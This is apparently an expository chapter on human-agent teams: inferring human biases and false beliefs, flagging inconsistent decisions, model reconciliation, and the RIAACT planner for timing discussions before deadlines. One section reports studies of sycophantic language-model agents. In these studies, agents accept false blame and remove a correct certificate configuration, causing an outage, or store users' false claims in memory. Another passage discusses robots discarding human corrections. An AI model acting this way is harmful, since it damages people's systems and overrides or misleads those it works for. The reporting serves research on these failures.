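In 2015, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman estimated preferences together with biases such as hyperbolic discounting and a failure to look far enough ahead. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe this work and point out how much detail a full account of human bias would need. One example is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects a judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for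 chocolate than for wine. A model therefore has to specify how strong each bias is in each setting, and perhaps for each person, and it will miss any bias that its designer left out.

Reliability can also change from minute to minute. *Pareto efficiency in synthesizing shared autonomy policies with temporal logic constraints* (2014) represents an operator's attention as an MDP with two states, no attention and full attention. Events such as a new workload move her between them. The method combines this MDP with models of how the task goes under the operator and under the automatic controller to determine when to switch control. Somebody has to supply the model of attention, though one could learn it from data. An ordinary MDP also assumes that the agent knows the current state. The calculation becomes harder if the agent has to infer whether the operator is paying attention.

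Suppose the hidden state is attention, and an operator is inattentive 20 per cent of the time. She makes mistakes in 40 per cent of her decisions when inattentive and 5 per cent when attentive, so her average error rate is 12 per cent. If she has just made a mistake, the chance that she is inattentive rises to 67 per cent. If inattention lasts from one decision to the next nine times in ten, her chance of another mistake is about 26 per cent, more than twice her average. A similar pattern could partly explain why failures predicted further failures in the robot assembly team. The model also suggests checking the next few decisions more carefully after a mistake, then returning to normal checks. It doesn't help when an attentive operator is confidently wrong.

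### Noise, false beliefs and what to do about them

A decision inconsistency is a conflict between a person's decision and the agent's judgement of it, as when Ana orders the car into the tunnel and the software calculates that the bridge is better. Either of them may be wrong. The consistency probability in RIAACT concerns this kind of inconsistency. Self-inconsistency involves only Ana, who takes the tunnel one morning and the bridge the next although nothing relevant has changed. An agent can detect self-inconsistency without knowing which route is better, but it needs to know which circumstances matter. Armstrong and Mindermann mention evidence that people assess even their own values differently depending on the order of the questions.

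Random error often makes a person's choices inconsistent. If the bridge is worth 10 and the tunnel 7.5, two independent choices by a Boltzmann-rational Ana will differ 47 per cent of the time at $\beta = 0.2$ and 14 per cent of the time at $\beta = 1$. If she instead firmly holds a false belief, she makes the same choice every morning, and it differs from the software's each time. Inconsistency doesn't prove that she is making mistakes, though, because she loses nothing by alternating between two equally good routes.

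Suppose Ana orders the tunnel once and her $\beta$ is 1. If her world model is accurate, the probability that she would order the tunnel by a slip is 0.08. If she wrongly believes the tunnel is clear, it might seem worth 12 to her, and she would choose it with probability 0.88. If the software had put the chance of such a false belief at 10 per cent, her order raises that estimate to 56 per cent. If the software asks her to choose again and she repeats the order, the estimate rises to 94 per cent, provided that she chooses afresh and doesn't just stick to her first answer.

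If the order was a slip, asking "Are you sure?" is enough, because she will pick the bridge 92 per cent of the time when she chooses again. If she has a false belief, the same question takes time and mostly gets the same answer. The software should instead tell her about the closure notice, which also lets her correct the software if the tunnel reopened an hour ago. Overriding her after a slip would probably do what she meant. If she believes the tunnel is clear, an override would look to her like a malfunction, and she might grab the wheel.

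An agent that treats a false belief as noise will also misjudge the person's other decisions. If it sees Ana take the tunnel every morning, it will lower its estimate of $\beta$, and will then doubt her decisions even on roads she has accurate beliefs about. Her false belief concerns only one tunnel, and the agent could correct it with one message.

### Why behaviour alone can't separate goals from errors

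So far we have assumed that Ana wants to catch her flight. But she may like the tunnel, perhaps because heights frighten her, in which case there is no error to correct. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that no amount of observation can rule out such alternatives without further assumptions.

In their proof, a person's policy $\pi$ specifies what she would do in every situation, and her reward function $R$ specifies how much she values each action in each situation. Her planner $p$ turns the reward function into a policy, and it includes all her biases and false beliefs. A planner and a reward function fit her behaviour if $p(R) = \pi$. The proof assumes that the observer already knows her whole policy, so watching her for longer would add nothing.

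Any reward function at all can then fit, given a suitable planner. Some of the combinations are absurd:

- Ana values exactly what she does, whatever it is, and plans perfectly. None of her actions is ever a mistake.
- Ana values nothing, and her planner produces the same behaviour regardless of what she values.
- Ana dislikes everything she does and always picks the worst option available.

A sensible account of a person's behaviour might be that she wants to catch her flight but has a false belief. The same behaviour also fits an account in which she wants to miss the flight and her planner reverses her goals before acting on them. These accounts always predict the same actions, so no experiment on her behaviour can choose between them.

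Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simpler explanation, the usual way scientists choose between rival explanations of the same data, doesn't help here. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Every combination that fits must contain enough information to produce Ana's policy, so none can be much simpler than the policy. The absurd combinations add only a line or two of code to the policy, so they are among the simplest possible. Reversing both the goals and the planner adds only two minus signs.

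These results hold for programming languages that can express such basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible account is more complex than the absurd ones. They argue that it must specify the size of every bias precisely, and that much of this information depends on contestable human judgements about what is rational.

One reply is to add assumptions. People regularly judge what others want and where they are being irrational, and these judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. The Boltzmann formula is one such assumption, but they think it is too strong because it leaves out bias. A weaker one is that people are usually somewhat better than chance at getting what they want, which is enough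 to reject the Ana who always picks the worst option. They also discuss treating biases as a good use of limited brainpower, but think this approach would be extremely hard to apply and wrongly equates people's goals with those of evolution.

Reddy and colleagues instead started with tasks whose goals they had set. In a simulation, a method that estimated goals and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than one that first learned beliefs from known goals. This approach works if volunteers adopt the goal they are given (someone who crashed the spacecraft on purpose would mislead the researchers) and if their beliefs carry over to new tasks. Human-agent teams often meet the first condition fairly well. A fire commander wants to save buildings, so the main uncertainty is how she plans. Electric Elves was a harder case, because a user who kept missing meetings might have been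 unpunctual or avoiding them.

Data about how a person reaches a decision could also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker game in which Alice has a very strong hand, but Bob bets as though his is even stronger. Alice calls. She might want Bob's money and expect to win because of her cards, or she might want to flatter him by losing and expect to lose because he seems confident. An observer who could see her reasoning, and be sure what each step referred to, could tell which explanation is true.

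An agent could also ask Ana what she wants. Her answer is one more piece of behaviour to interpret, so it can settle the question only if the agent assumes that she is honest and knows what she wants. That assumption is reasonable in most teams, and making it is much easier than developing a theory of her biases.

### Language models as simulated people

Large language models are trained on a vast amount of text about human behaviour, so designers might hope to use one as a ready-made model of a fallible person. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared five language models' predictions with people's choices in 9,831 problems. Each problem was a choice between two gambles with stated prizes and probabilities, answered by at least 15 people. The rational benchmark was to pick the gamble with the higher average payout.

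People's choices had a correlation of 0.48 with that benchmark. When GPT-4o was told to reason step by step and predict what a person would choose, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the benchmark but 0.61 with people's actual choices. The best of the five models, GPT-4-Turbo, reached 0.64 with the actual choices. Step-by-step reasoning raised the correlation with human choices but increased the average squared error for three of the four models tested with and without it. The error increased partly because a model that reasoned gave one definite answer per problem, while people were often divided. GPT-4o's predictions were closer to the human choices when it was asked what monkeys would choose than when it was asked about humans.

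All five models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave several families of language models experiments designed by psychologists and economists to reveal human biases. Larger and more advanced models answered more like people in tasks about preferences, but in tasks about beliefs, advanced large models often answered rationally where people tend not to. Telling the models to decide rationally also reduced their biases. A simulated commander built on such a model might therefore reproduce people's attitudes to risk but make too few of their errors in forming beliefs, and the wording of the prompt could change how often it made errors.

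Neither study tested the errors that matter most in a human-agent team. Liu and colleagues stated the probabilities of their gambles, which left little room for a false world model, and nobody had to answer while robots waited. A designer who tests an agent's checks on this kind of simulated person could easily underestimate how much checking people need.

Liu and colleagues also had the models infer people's preferences from their choices. GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with those of human observers, because both treated the choices as rational. An agent that reads Ana's order this way will tend to conclude that she wants the tunnel, and may drive her there without mentioning the closure.

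## Detecting that the human and the agent see the world differently

Before the car's software can tell Ana about the closure, it has to detect that her view of the tunnel differs from its own. It could work out what she believes, or it could predict the result of her decision and check whether that result looks bad. Predicting the result needs much less information, and RIAACT, the planner for disaster response, uses this approach.

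### Predicting a loss

In RIAACT, a person's decision is inconsistent if the agent predicts, from its own local information, that the decision will substantially lower the team's average reward. Schurr and colleagues point out that a commander may have an overview of the whole disaster, but there may be no time to give her an accurate picture of what each agent faces. If she sends a fire engine down a street that its software has recorded as blocked, the software predicts a large loss and flags the order.

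The test is stricter for agents than for people. An agent's decision is inconsistent whenever the person disagrees with it, but a person's decision is inconsistent only if the agent predicts a substantial loss. The person's other decisions all count as consistent, even those the agent has too little information to question. An engine whose software has no data about the street would therefore accept the order just as if it had checked the route and found no problem. Schurr and colleagues allow for finer categories, so a designer could have the software ask another engine for data when it can't judge an order.

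The check also misses errors that the person and the agent share. If Ana and the car rely on the same out-of-date traffic feed, they will both choose the tunnel even though it is closed. They may also agree for different reasons. Suppose Ana chooses the bridge because she wrongly thinks the tunnel charges a toll, while the car chooses it because the tunnel is closed. The check detects no disagreement today, but they will disagree when the tunnel reopens, perhaps with less time to discuss it. Small losses can go undetected too. A habit that adds one minute to each of Ana's trips will never trigger a check set at five minutes, though she loses more than four hours over 250 trips.

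### Setting the threshold

The designer has to decide how large a predicted loss must be to count as "substantial", and because the agent's predictions contain errors, any threshold will cause some mistakes. In an invented example, a commander makes 100 decisions. Ninety are good, and each of the other ten would lose four buildings. The agent's estimate of each loss has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of two buildings.

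| Predicted loss needed for a flag | Good decisions flagged (of 90) | Bad decisions flagged (of 10) | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 building | 28 | 9 | 25% |
| 2 buildings | 14 | 8 | 37% |
| 3 buildings | 6 | 7 | 53% |
| 4 buildings | 2 | 5 | 71% |

The best threshold depends on the value of the time an objection takes. If every correct objection saves the four buildings and every objection takes time worth one building, a threshold of three does best of the four thresholds. If the time is worth only a quarter of a building, thresholds of one and two do about equally well, and both do better than three.

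In their simulations, Schurr and colleagues assumed that raising a detected inconsistency would be useful half the time ($P(IU) = 0.5$). The agent in the example would need a threshold of nearly three buildings to reach that probability, even if the commander accepted every correct objection. The simulations started after the agent had detected an inconsistency, so they don't show how accurate the detector is.

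False alarms also add up across a team. In RIAACT, an agent that detects an inconsistency commits the whole team to resolving it, which prevents several agents from raising the same objection separately. But if each of six agents independently flags 5 per cent of good decisions by mistake, about 26 per cent of the commander's good decisions will draw an objection from at least one agent.

### A slip, a false belief or a wrong map

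A predicted loss doesn't explain why the person made the decision. Suppose an operator sends a search robot into a corridor that its map marks as blocked. If she knows that the corridor is blocked, she would choose it only by a slip, with probability 0.05. If she falsely believes it is open, she would choose it with probability 0.9. Before her order, the robot's software puts the chance of this false belief at 0.1. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a false belief against a slip are now

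$$\frac{0.1}{0.9}\times\frac{0.9}{0.05} = 2$$

or 2 to 1. A second independent choice of the same corridor multiplies the odds by 18 again, to 36 to 1. Because she may repeat an order without reconsidering it, better evidence would be a new decision that depends on the same belief, such as sending a second robot to a room that it can reach only through the corridor.

This calculation assumes that the corridor is blocked, but the map may be wrong. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the corridor is open and that, if it is, the operator knows. She would then also choose it with probability 0.9. After she chooses the corridor once, the probability is 49 per cent that she has a false belief, 26 per cent that the map is wrong and 25 per cent that she slipped. After she chooses it twice, the probabilities are 64, 34 and 2 per cent.

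If she keeps choosing the corridor, the robot can almost rule out a slip. But the repetition doesn't help it tell whether her belief or its own map is wrong, because she would give the same orders in either case. Her false belief remains 1.9 times as likely as the wrong map, however many times she repeats the choice. The robot needs evidence about the corridor itself, which it could get from a camera or by asking her how she knows.

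A common simplification, which assumes that the person knows the true state of the world, removes one of these explanations. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) makes this assumption in its model of an observer who watches someone act and infers that person's goals and beliefs. The observer gives each combination of goal and starting situation a weight, then multiplies the weight by the probability of each action under that combination. Under this assumption, the person's choices are also evidence about the state of the world. In the corridor example, after two orders, a robot that made this assumption would be 94 per cent sure that the corridor was open. The robot could learn well from an operator with a better view, but it could never detect that she had a false belief.

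### Estimating the person's world model

The corridor calculation works only if somebody has thought of the possible false belief in advance. The method that Reddy and colleagues used to estimate Lunar Lander players' beliefs about the game's physics searches a whole range of possible models instead. Let $T$ be a candidate for what the person believes about the effects of her actions. For each practice task $i$, with known rewards $R_i$, the value she would see in an action is

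$$Q_i(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T}\bigl[R_i(s,a,s') + \gamma V_i(s')\bigr], \qquad V_i(s) = \log\sum_{a}\exp Q_i(s,a)$$

The value of an action $a$ in state $s$ is the reward the human expects from it plus the value of the state $s'$ she expects to reach, with $\gamma$ reducing the weight of later rewards. The Boltzmann formula uses these values to predict her actions, and the best estimate of $T$ is the one that predicts them most accurately across all the tasks.

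Like the Lunar Lander assistant, an agent could compare where the person expects a command to take her with where it will take her, and treat a large difference as a sign of disagreement. It could then object to a false belief before the belief leads to a bad decision, which a check on predicted losses can't do. Reddy and colleagues describe similar earlier work by Rafferty and colleagues on educational games. The method infers which of a fixed list of false beliefs a student holds and uses that to choose a hint.

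The method would inherit the agent's errors, though, because it treats the agent's model of the real dynamics as correct. Any difference between that model and the operator's estimated beliefs would look like the operator's mistake. One version also assumes that the operator expects only results that some action can achieve in the real dynamics. This made the estimates more accurate for simulated users whose beliefs were close to the truth. But if the agent's model has the corridor blocked, this version can't represent an operator who expects the robot to drive through it.

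### The smallest correction to the person's model

A complete estimate of a person's world model may differ from the agent's own model in dozens of details, most of them irrelevant to the decision. Model reconciliation is a method for finding the few that matter. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* for robots whose plans look strange to people.

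Their example is Fetch, a robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, because otherwise it can topple over. To carry a block to another location, it picks the block up, tucks its arm (which also lowers its torso), moves and puts the block down. A person who doesn't know about the danger expects it to pick up the block, move and put the block down, so the tuck looks like a wasted step.

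The method writes each party's model as a set of single facts, such as "moving requires a tucked arm". It starts from the person's model $M^H$ and changes one fact at a time, always towards the robot's version, until the robot's plan $\pi^*$ is as cheap as any other plan. The shortest sufficient explanation solves

$$\min_{\hat M}\ \bigl|\Gamma(\hat M)\,\triangle\,\Gamma(M^H)\bigr| \quad\text{subject to}\quad C(\pi^*,\hat M) = C^*_{\hat M}$$

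Here $\hat M$ is the person's model after the explanation, and $\Gamma$ turns a model into its set of facts. The goal is to change as few facts as possible, on the condition that the plan's cost in the new model, $C(\pi^*,\hat M)$, equals the lowest cost of any plan in that model, $C^*_{\hat M}$.

Fetch needs to explain only one fact, that moving requires a tucked arm, for the person to see its four-step plan as the best one available. If the robot told him only that moving requires a lowered torso, the plan would look even worse. He doesn't know that tucking the arm lowers the torso, so he would conclude that the robot had left out a step.

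The shortest explanation can also stop working when the person learns more. If he later hears that moving requires a lowered torso, the plan will again seem to lack a step. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore also define explanations that remain sufficient whatever other differences the person discovers. Here, the robot would also have to tell him that tucking the arm lowers the torso. These longer explanations give him more to absorb. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making*, a 2020 survey, points out that several explanations may be equally short, and that people don't value them equally.

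Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the robot already has the person's model, in the same format as its own, and that the person can work out the best plan himself. They accept that a real robot would have to learn the person's model. The method can't reveal that the robot is wrong, because every change brings the person's model closer to the robot's, though they mention that the person could respond by negotiating a change to the robot's model.

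It is also somewhat unclear which model the method corrects. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) defines it as the person's estimate of the robot's model, which may differ from their own beliefs about the world. Ana may know that the car's software has received a closure notice. The car's choice of the bridge then makes sense to her and needs no explanation, but she may still think the notice is out of date.

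To check a person's decision, an agent could look for the smallest change to its own model that would make the decision sensible. If Ana orders a route through a tunnel that the agent believes is closed, the smallest change is probably that the tunnel has reopened. The agent could then check with the traffic service, or ask Ana if she has heard that the tunnel is open, without assuming which of them is wrong.

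### Human behaviour that fits none of the agent's explanations

Sometimes no small change to the agent's model can explain what a person does, because the model leaves out something she cares about. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) treats behaviour that the robot can't explain as a warning that the robot's model may be incomplete.

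Bobu and colleagues' robot arm learns how to carry a cup from a shelf to a table from people who guide it. It assumes that they care about some mixture of moving efficiently, keeping the cup close to the table and keeping it away from a laptop. Each possible mixture is a hypothesis $\theta$. Most earlier methods fixed $\beta$, which represents how reliably a person chooses good options, and estimated only $\theta$, but this robot estimates both. It raises a flag if, for every $\theta$ it can represent, the most probable $\beta$ is below a set threshold. In that case, the person's choices look almost random even under the hypothesis that explains them best.

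Given a perfect simulated demonstration of keeping the cup near the table, the robot identified the right hypothesis and inferred a high $\beta$. When a real person demonstrated the same goal less exactly, the robot still identified the right hypothesis, with a somewhat lower $\beta$. Another simulated demonstration was also perfect, but its goal was to keep the cup away from the person's body, which none of the robot's hypotheses covered. The robot spread its probability almost evenly over all of them and inferred a very low $\beta$. An agent that took this $\beta$ at face value would conclude that the demonstrator was very unreliable, even though the demonstration was perfect.

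The robot can also estimate $\beta$ from a single push. It compares the push with the gentlest one that would have had the same effect on the features it models. If the person used far more force than that, she was probably trying to achieve something outside those features. In one test, a person kept pushing the arm to hold a mug upright, but the robot modeled only distance from the table. With $\beta$ fixed, the robot wrongly learned from these pushes to change its distance from the table, and its path began to oscillate. When it estimated $\beta$, it largely ignored the pushes and moved smoothly, but it still didn't learn to keep the mug upright.

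Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working jointly with a person should stop and ask when it detects such a misfit. They also say that a robot doing its own task near a person could discard a correction it can't explain and carry on. Discarding the correction amounts to overriding the person, which is hard to defend when the misfit is evidence that the robot doesn't understand what she wants, because she may be correcting for something its designers left out.

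A misfit can also go undetected. Bobu and colleagues concede that a robot may explain an input fairly well with the wrong hypothesis and attribute the rest to slight noise. This becomes more likely as the robot's hypotheses become more flexible, and the robot would then need many more inputs to find that no single hypothesis fits them all. They tested the method only on arm movements with a few features. False beliefs can also make a person's behaviour hard to explain, so the agent can infer from a low $\beta$ that its account of her is missing something, but not what is missing.

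### Language models that go along with the user

The detectors described so far help only if the agent acts on what it detects. Language models often don't because of sycophancy, the tendency to give way to a mistaken user. Developers train these models partly on people's ratings of their answers. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) summarizes 2023 research by Sharma and colleagues that traced sycophancy partly to those ratings, which favoured answers that sounded agreeable.

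*XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a user's bad advice harms the performance of agents built on language models. It added a confident but wrong suggestion to each task in six existing benchmarks and left the task itself unchanged, so an agent could still succeed by ignoring the advice. The benchmarks included τ²-bench, in which a simulated customer asks for help, and Terminal-Bench, which consists of command-line work.

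| Model | τ²-bench score | With bad advice | Terminal-Bench score | With bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.8 | 65.8 | 67.4 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 85.6 | 53.8 | 68.5 | 44.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 91.4 | 67.2 | 67.4 | 53.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.2 | 79.2 | 67.9 | 61.7 |
| GPT 5.5 | 89.1 | 68.8 | 76.5 | 58.0 |

The τ²-bench scores fell even though Wu and colleagues had told the simulated customers to accept the agent's guidance if it pushed back. Scores fell further when the customer demanded a detailed explanation before approving a better solution. Telling the agent to watch for misguided requests helped only partly.

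The comparison between models is less certain. On Terminal-Bench, each Gemini model was tested with bad advice it had written itself, while the other two models were given advice written by Gemini 3.5 Flash. A model may find its own suggestions especially plausible. Claude Opus 4.8 also lost least on τ²-bench, where human experts had designed the advice. But on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs, its score fell from 90.0 to 75.5, a larger drop than any Gemini model's.

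A lower score can mean either that the agent missed the error or that it spotted the error and complied anyway. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) separated these failures in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* by blaming agents for problems they hadn't caused. In one task, an infrastructure leader blames a correctly configured security certificate for a fault. The agent finds no replacement and recognizes that removing the certificate's configuration would cut off secure connections to the site, but removes it anyway and causes an outage.

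Across 365 such tasks, the worst of 14 models damaged correct work in 60 per cent of runs. Weaker models tended to accept the blame and then make the damaging change. Stronger ones often made such changes even after finding evidence that their work was correct, so better detection alone wouldn't have prevented the damage. Another language model judged whether each agent accepted the blame and whether it used the evidence. In the runs that human experts checked, they agreed with it 85 per cent of the time on blame and 88 per cent on evidence. The damage figures don't depend on those judgements, because Mao and colleagues measured harm by replaying later events, such as attempts to connect to the site.

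The agents in these tasks couldn't prove the accusation false because the decisive facts were on systems they had no access to. Under RIAACT's definition, such an instruction would be consistent, since the agent has too little information to object. Mao and colleagues instead think the agent should leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence. Their approach seems better when the existing work has passed its checks and a change would do damage. They reduced the harm by 74 per cent by adding a check outside the model that could block damaging changes. That check used signals from the benchmark, and a deployed system might not have equally good ones.

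Agents don't always give way to users. Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Agreement*, found only low to modest drops in performance when users contradicted agents doing financial tasks. But most of the models failed when information about the user's preferences conflicted with the right answer. An agent may therefore keep its answer when a user openly disagrees, yet still change it to suit the user's preferences. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) lists subtler forms of sycophancy, such as softening a disagreement or leaving out a correction. These are hard to detect because the agent never openly endorses the error.

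An agent that keeps notes between conversations can also adopt a user's mistake. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) tested sixteen models on 1,600 tasks in which an agent could save a user's claim to its memory. In a later conversation, without access to the original one, the agent could rely on the saved claim as trusted information. A strong instruction against saving such claims removed the extra failures in later conversations. Without such an instruction, the person and the agent come to share a false belief, and comparing their views will reveal no disagreement.

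## Deciding how long to argue before a deadline

Suppose the car's software detects that Ana is wrong about the tunnel, and the junction is twenty seconds ahead. Telling her about the closure notice takes a few seconds. She may reply that the notice is out of date, which takes a few more. If they are still talking at the junction, the car will pass it with nothing decided. The software therefore has to judge whether there is time for a discussion and, if so, when to end it.

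Schurr and colleagues designed RIAACT (Resolving Inconsistencies with Adjustable Autonomy in Continuous Time) to make this judgement. They published a first version in 2008 and extended it in 2009 to let the agents interrupt an action already under way. Neither version specifies how the two parties should settle a disagreement. The planner needs only the likely time to settle it and the value of agreement.

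### Seven states and five actions

RIAACT models one team decision at a time, such as which fire the engines should go to next. The decision is always in one of seven states. In the 2009 version, the rewards in the table are the number of buildings saved out of ten at risk.

| State | Situation | Available actions | Reward if carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A_a$ | The agents have control | Decide, transfer | |
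| $H_a$ | The human has control | Decide, transfer | |
| $A_{dc}$ | The agents have decided and the human agrees | Execute | 6 |
| $A_{di}$ | The agents have decided and the human disagrees | Execute, resolve | 5 |
| $H_{dc}$ | The human has decided and the agents have no objection | Execute | 10 |
| $H_{di}$ | The human has decided and the agents predict a substantial loss | Execute, resolve | 7.5 |
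| Finish | The team has carried out the decision | | |

The party in control can transfer control or decide, and its decision may be consistent or inconsistent with the other party's view. A decision is consistent with probability $P(c,H)$ if a human makes it and $P(c,A)$ if the agents do, and both were 0.5 in the experiments. "Resolve" is the discussion that leads from an inconsistent state to a consistent one, and "execute" carries out the decision. The fifth action, "interrupt", appeared in 2009 and stops another action before it finishes.

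The 2008 paper gives a reward of 6, not 10, for a consistent human decision, which is probably a misprint. A reward of 6 would make agreement with the human worth less than disagreement, so the agents would never have a reason to discuss her decision, but under the published policy they do.

With the 2009 rewards, a human decision made without discussion is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 7.5 = 8.75 buildings on average, and a decision by the agents is worth 5.5. The agents should therefore leave the decision to the human if she can make it in time. In the 2008 settings, she takes about three seconds to decide and the agents take half a second. Transfers and execution also take half a second each.

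Under the resulting policy, the agents transfer the decision to the human if more than 3.9 seconds remain and take it back if 3.6 seconds or less remain. Between those times, whoever has control keeps it, because a transfer would use up time. Scerri and colleagues had planned similar handovers with their HA strategy, but RIAACT also plans what happens after the human has answered.

### A value for every moment

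An ordinary MDP can account for a deadline only if its states include the time. Dividing twenty seconds into hundredths of a second would turn RIAACT's seven states into 14,000. Longer steps would mean fewer states but would also limit when the agents can act. With four-second steps, they could end a discussion after four or eight seconds, but not after five.

A time-dependent MDP avoids the choice by keeping few states and attaching a function of time to each. Boyan and Littman introduced this model in 2000 in *Exact Solutions to Time-Dependent MDPs*. In one of their examples, a traveller commutes from San Francisco to a NASA research centre and aims to arrive by nine o'clock. The 14 states describe her location and the traffic. At one point in heavy traffic, she can drive all the way or drive to a railway station. Driving to the station is better shortly before a train leaves, if she has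 time to catch it. The best action therefore changes back and forth during the morning even though her location and the traffic are the same.

For problems with a deadline, we can write the value of being in state $s$ with time $t$ left as

$$V(s,t)=\max_a \sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\int_0^t p_{s,a}(t')\bigl[R(s,a,s')+V(s',t-t')\bigr]\,dt'$$

Here $p_{s,a}(t')$ is the probability density of action $a$ taking time $t'$. If the action takes $t'$, the team receives the reward $R$ and continues from the next state, $s'$, with $t-t'$ left. The integral stops at $t$ because an action that finishes after the deadline yields no reward.

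In the 2008 version of RIAACT, only the deadline can cut a discussion short. Let $F(t)$ be the probability that the discussion ends within the remaining time $t$. If we ignore the time needed to carry out the decision, discussing a disputed human decision is worth $10F(t)$, while giving way at once is worth 7.5, so discussion is better only if $F(t)$ is above 0.75. In Schurr and colleagues' main example, the discussion's length is normally distributed with a mean of 9 seconds and a standard deviation of 5 seconds, so the agents should start it only if at least 12.4 seconds remain.

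For a disputed decision by the agents, with rewards of 6 and 5, the same calculation gives 13.8 seconds, while the 2008 paper reports 14.8 seconds. Most of the difference probably comes from execution time and the solver's approximations.

### Breaking off the discussion

In the simulated fires, the deadline is when the fire spreads to adjacent buildings and becomes uncontrollable. If a human decision turns out to be inconsistent 8.7 seconds before the deadline, the 2009 policy is to discuss it for up to 5.2 seconds. If the two sides agree within that time, they carry out the agreed decision. Otherwise, the agents carry out the human's choice.

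We can check by hand that this is worthwhile. If the agents break off after $\tau$ seconds, the expected number of buildings saved is

$$EU(\tau)=10\,F(\tau)+7.5\,\bigl(1-F(\tau)\bigr)$$

This ignores execution delays and assumes that every completed discussion leads to the better decision. With Normal(9,5), $F(5.2)$ is 0.22, so the expected result is about 8.1 buildings. Giving way at once saves 7.5. Discussing without being able to stop saves 10 × 0.48 = 4.8, because the team misses the deadline more than half the time. (A normal distribution with these values also gives 3.6 per cent of discussions a negative length. Without those, the first figure is 8.0.)

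The next table repeats the calculation for the five distributions that Schurr and colleagues used in 2008. The stopping time stays at 5.2 seconds in every row, although the best time would differ somewhat between rows.

| Length of discussion: mean (standard deviation), in seconds | Chance it ends within 5.2 s | Buildings saved if the agents can stop at 5.2 s | Chance it ends within 8.7 s | Buildings saved if they can't stop |
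|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (1) | 99% | 10.0 | Nearly 100% | 10.0 |
| 6 (4) | 42% | 8.6 | 75% | 7.5 |
| 9 (5) | 22% | 8.1 | 48% | 4.8 |
| 12 (6) | 13% | 7.8 | 29% | 2.9 |
| 12 (2) | Below 0.1% | 7.5 | 5% | 0.5 |

If a discussion cannot be interrupted, starting one with 8.7 seconds left is clearly worthwhile only in the first row. When interruption is possible, starting a discussion does no harm in this simplified calculation, because the agents can always return to the human's choice. The benefit is small in the lower rows, though, because most discussions end without agreement.

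Stopping at 5.2 seconds leaves 3.5 seconds in reserve. Carrying out a decision takes half a second on average but sometimes takes much longer, and missing the deadline loses every building. One guess at how the published figure arises is that interrupting also takes half a second on average and only half of completed discussions improve the decision. Under these assumptions, another second of discussion after 5.2 seconds has about an 8 per cent chance of producing agreement, which adds about 0.10 buildings to the expected result. The extra risk of missing the deadline subtracts about the same amount, so 5.2 seconds is almost exactly the best time to stop.

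### Durations as chains of phases

Solving a time-dependent MDP requires combining the probability distributions of successive actions, which soon becomes complicated. Boyan and Littman could solve their problems exactly only if each action had a limited list of possible durations. RIAACT uses a later method, CPH, which Marecki, Koenig and Tambe presented in 2007 in *A Fast Analytical Algorithm for Solving Markov Decision Processes with Real-Valued Resources*. CPH replaces each duration with a chain of shorter phases whose lengths follow exponential distributions.

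Exponential durations are memoryless, so a phase that lasts two seconds on average and has already lasted ten will still last another two on average. The solver doesn't have to record how long the current phase has lasted. A single phase would be a poor model of a discussion because its most likely length is close to zero, but several in a row produce a distribution with a peak in the middle. Four phases averaging 2.25 seconds each have a total mean of 9 seconds and a standard deviation of 4.5, which is close to Normal(9,5).

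Marecki and colleagues use the example of Normal(2,1), which they replace with three phases that have slightly different rates. They then give every phase the rate of the fastest one and compensate by giving the slower ones a 1 or 2 per cent chance of repeating. This step, called uniformization, leaves the overall distribution unchanged. Younes and Simmons, in *Solving generalized semi-Markov decision processes using continuous phase-type distributions*, had already combined phases and uniformization to turn problems with irregular timing into ordinary MDPs.

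Once every phase has the same rate $\lambda$, each piece of a value function has the form

$$V(t)=c_1-e^{-\lambda t}\left(c_2+c_3\lambda t+\dots+c_{n+1}\frac{(\lambda t)^{n-1}}{(n-1)!}\right)$$

The solver can store this as the list $[c_1,c_2,\dots,c_{n+1}]$. In the simplest case, adding a phase before a reward repeats the first number in the list. An immediate reward of 10 is $[10]$. If one phase has to finish first, the list becomes $[10,10]$, which means $10-10e^{-\lambda t}$, or 10 times the chance that the phase ends in time. With two phases it is $[10,10,10]$. The solver finds when the policy changes by comparing the functions for different actions and finding the times at which one overtakes another.

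In one test, a simulated Mars rover could return to its base to send data or first collect rock samples from up to three sites. With less than 0.8 units of time left at the start, it should return immediately, and with more it should visit a site first. CPH took 2 milliseconds to find a policy within 1 per cent of the best one, while the leading earlier algorithm with a similar guarantee took 1,000. When the action durations followed a Weibull distribution, which CPH had to approximate with five phases, CPH took 149 milliseconds and the earlier algorithm took 4,471.

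Modeling a more predictable duration takes more phases. In a chain of $n$ identical phases, the standard deviation is the mean divided by $\sqrt{n}$. Normal(12,2) would need 36 phases, since its mean is six times its standard deviation. With only a few phases, the planner would treat such a discussion as far less predictable than it is, and might give it time because it overestimates the very small chance of an early agreement.

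In the 2007 method, actions couldn't be interrupted. The 2009 version of RIAACT adds transitory states, which represent an action that has started but not finished. In a transitory state, the agents can let the action continue or interrupt it. The solver can calculate the value of each choice as it does in any other state.

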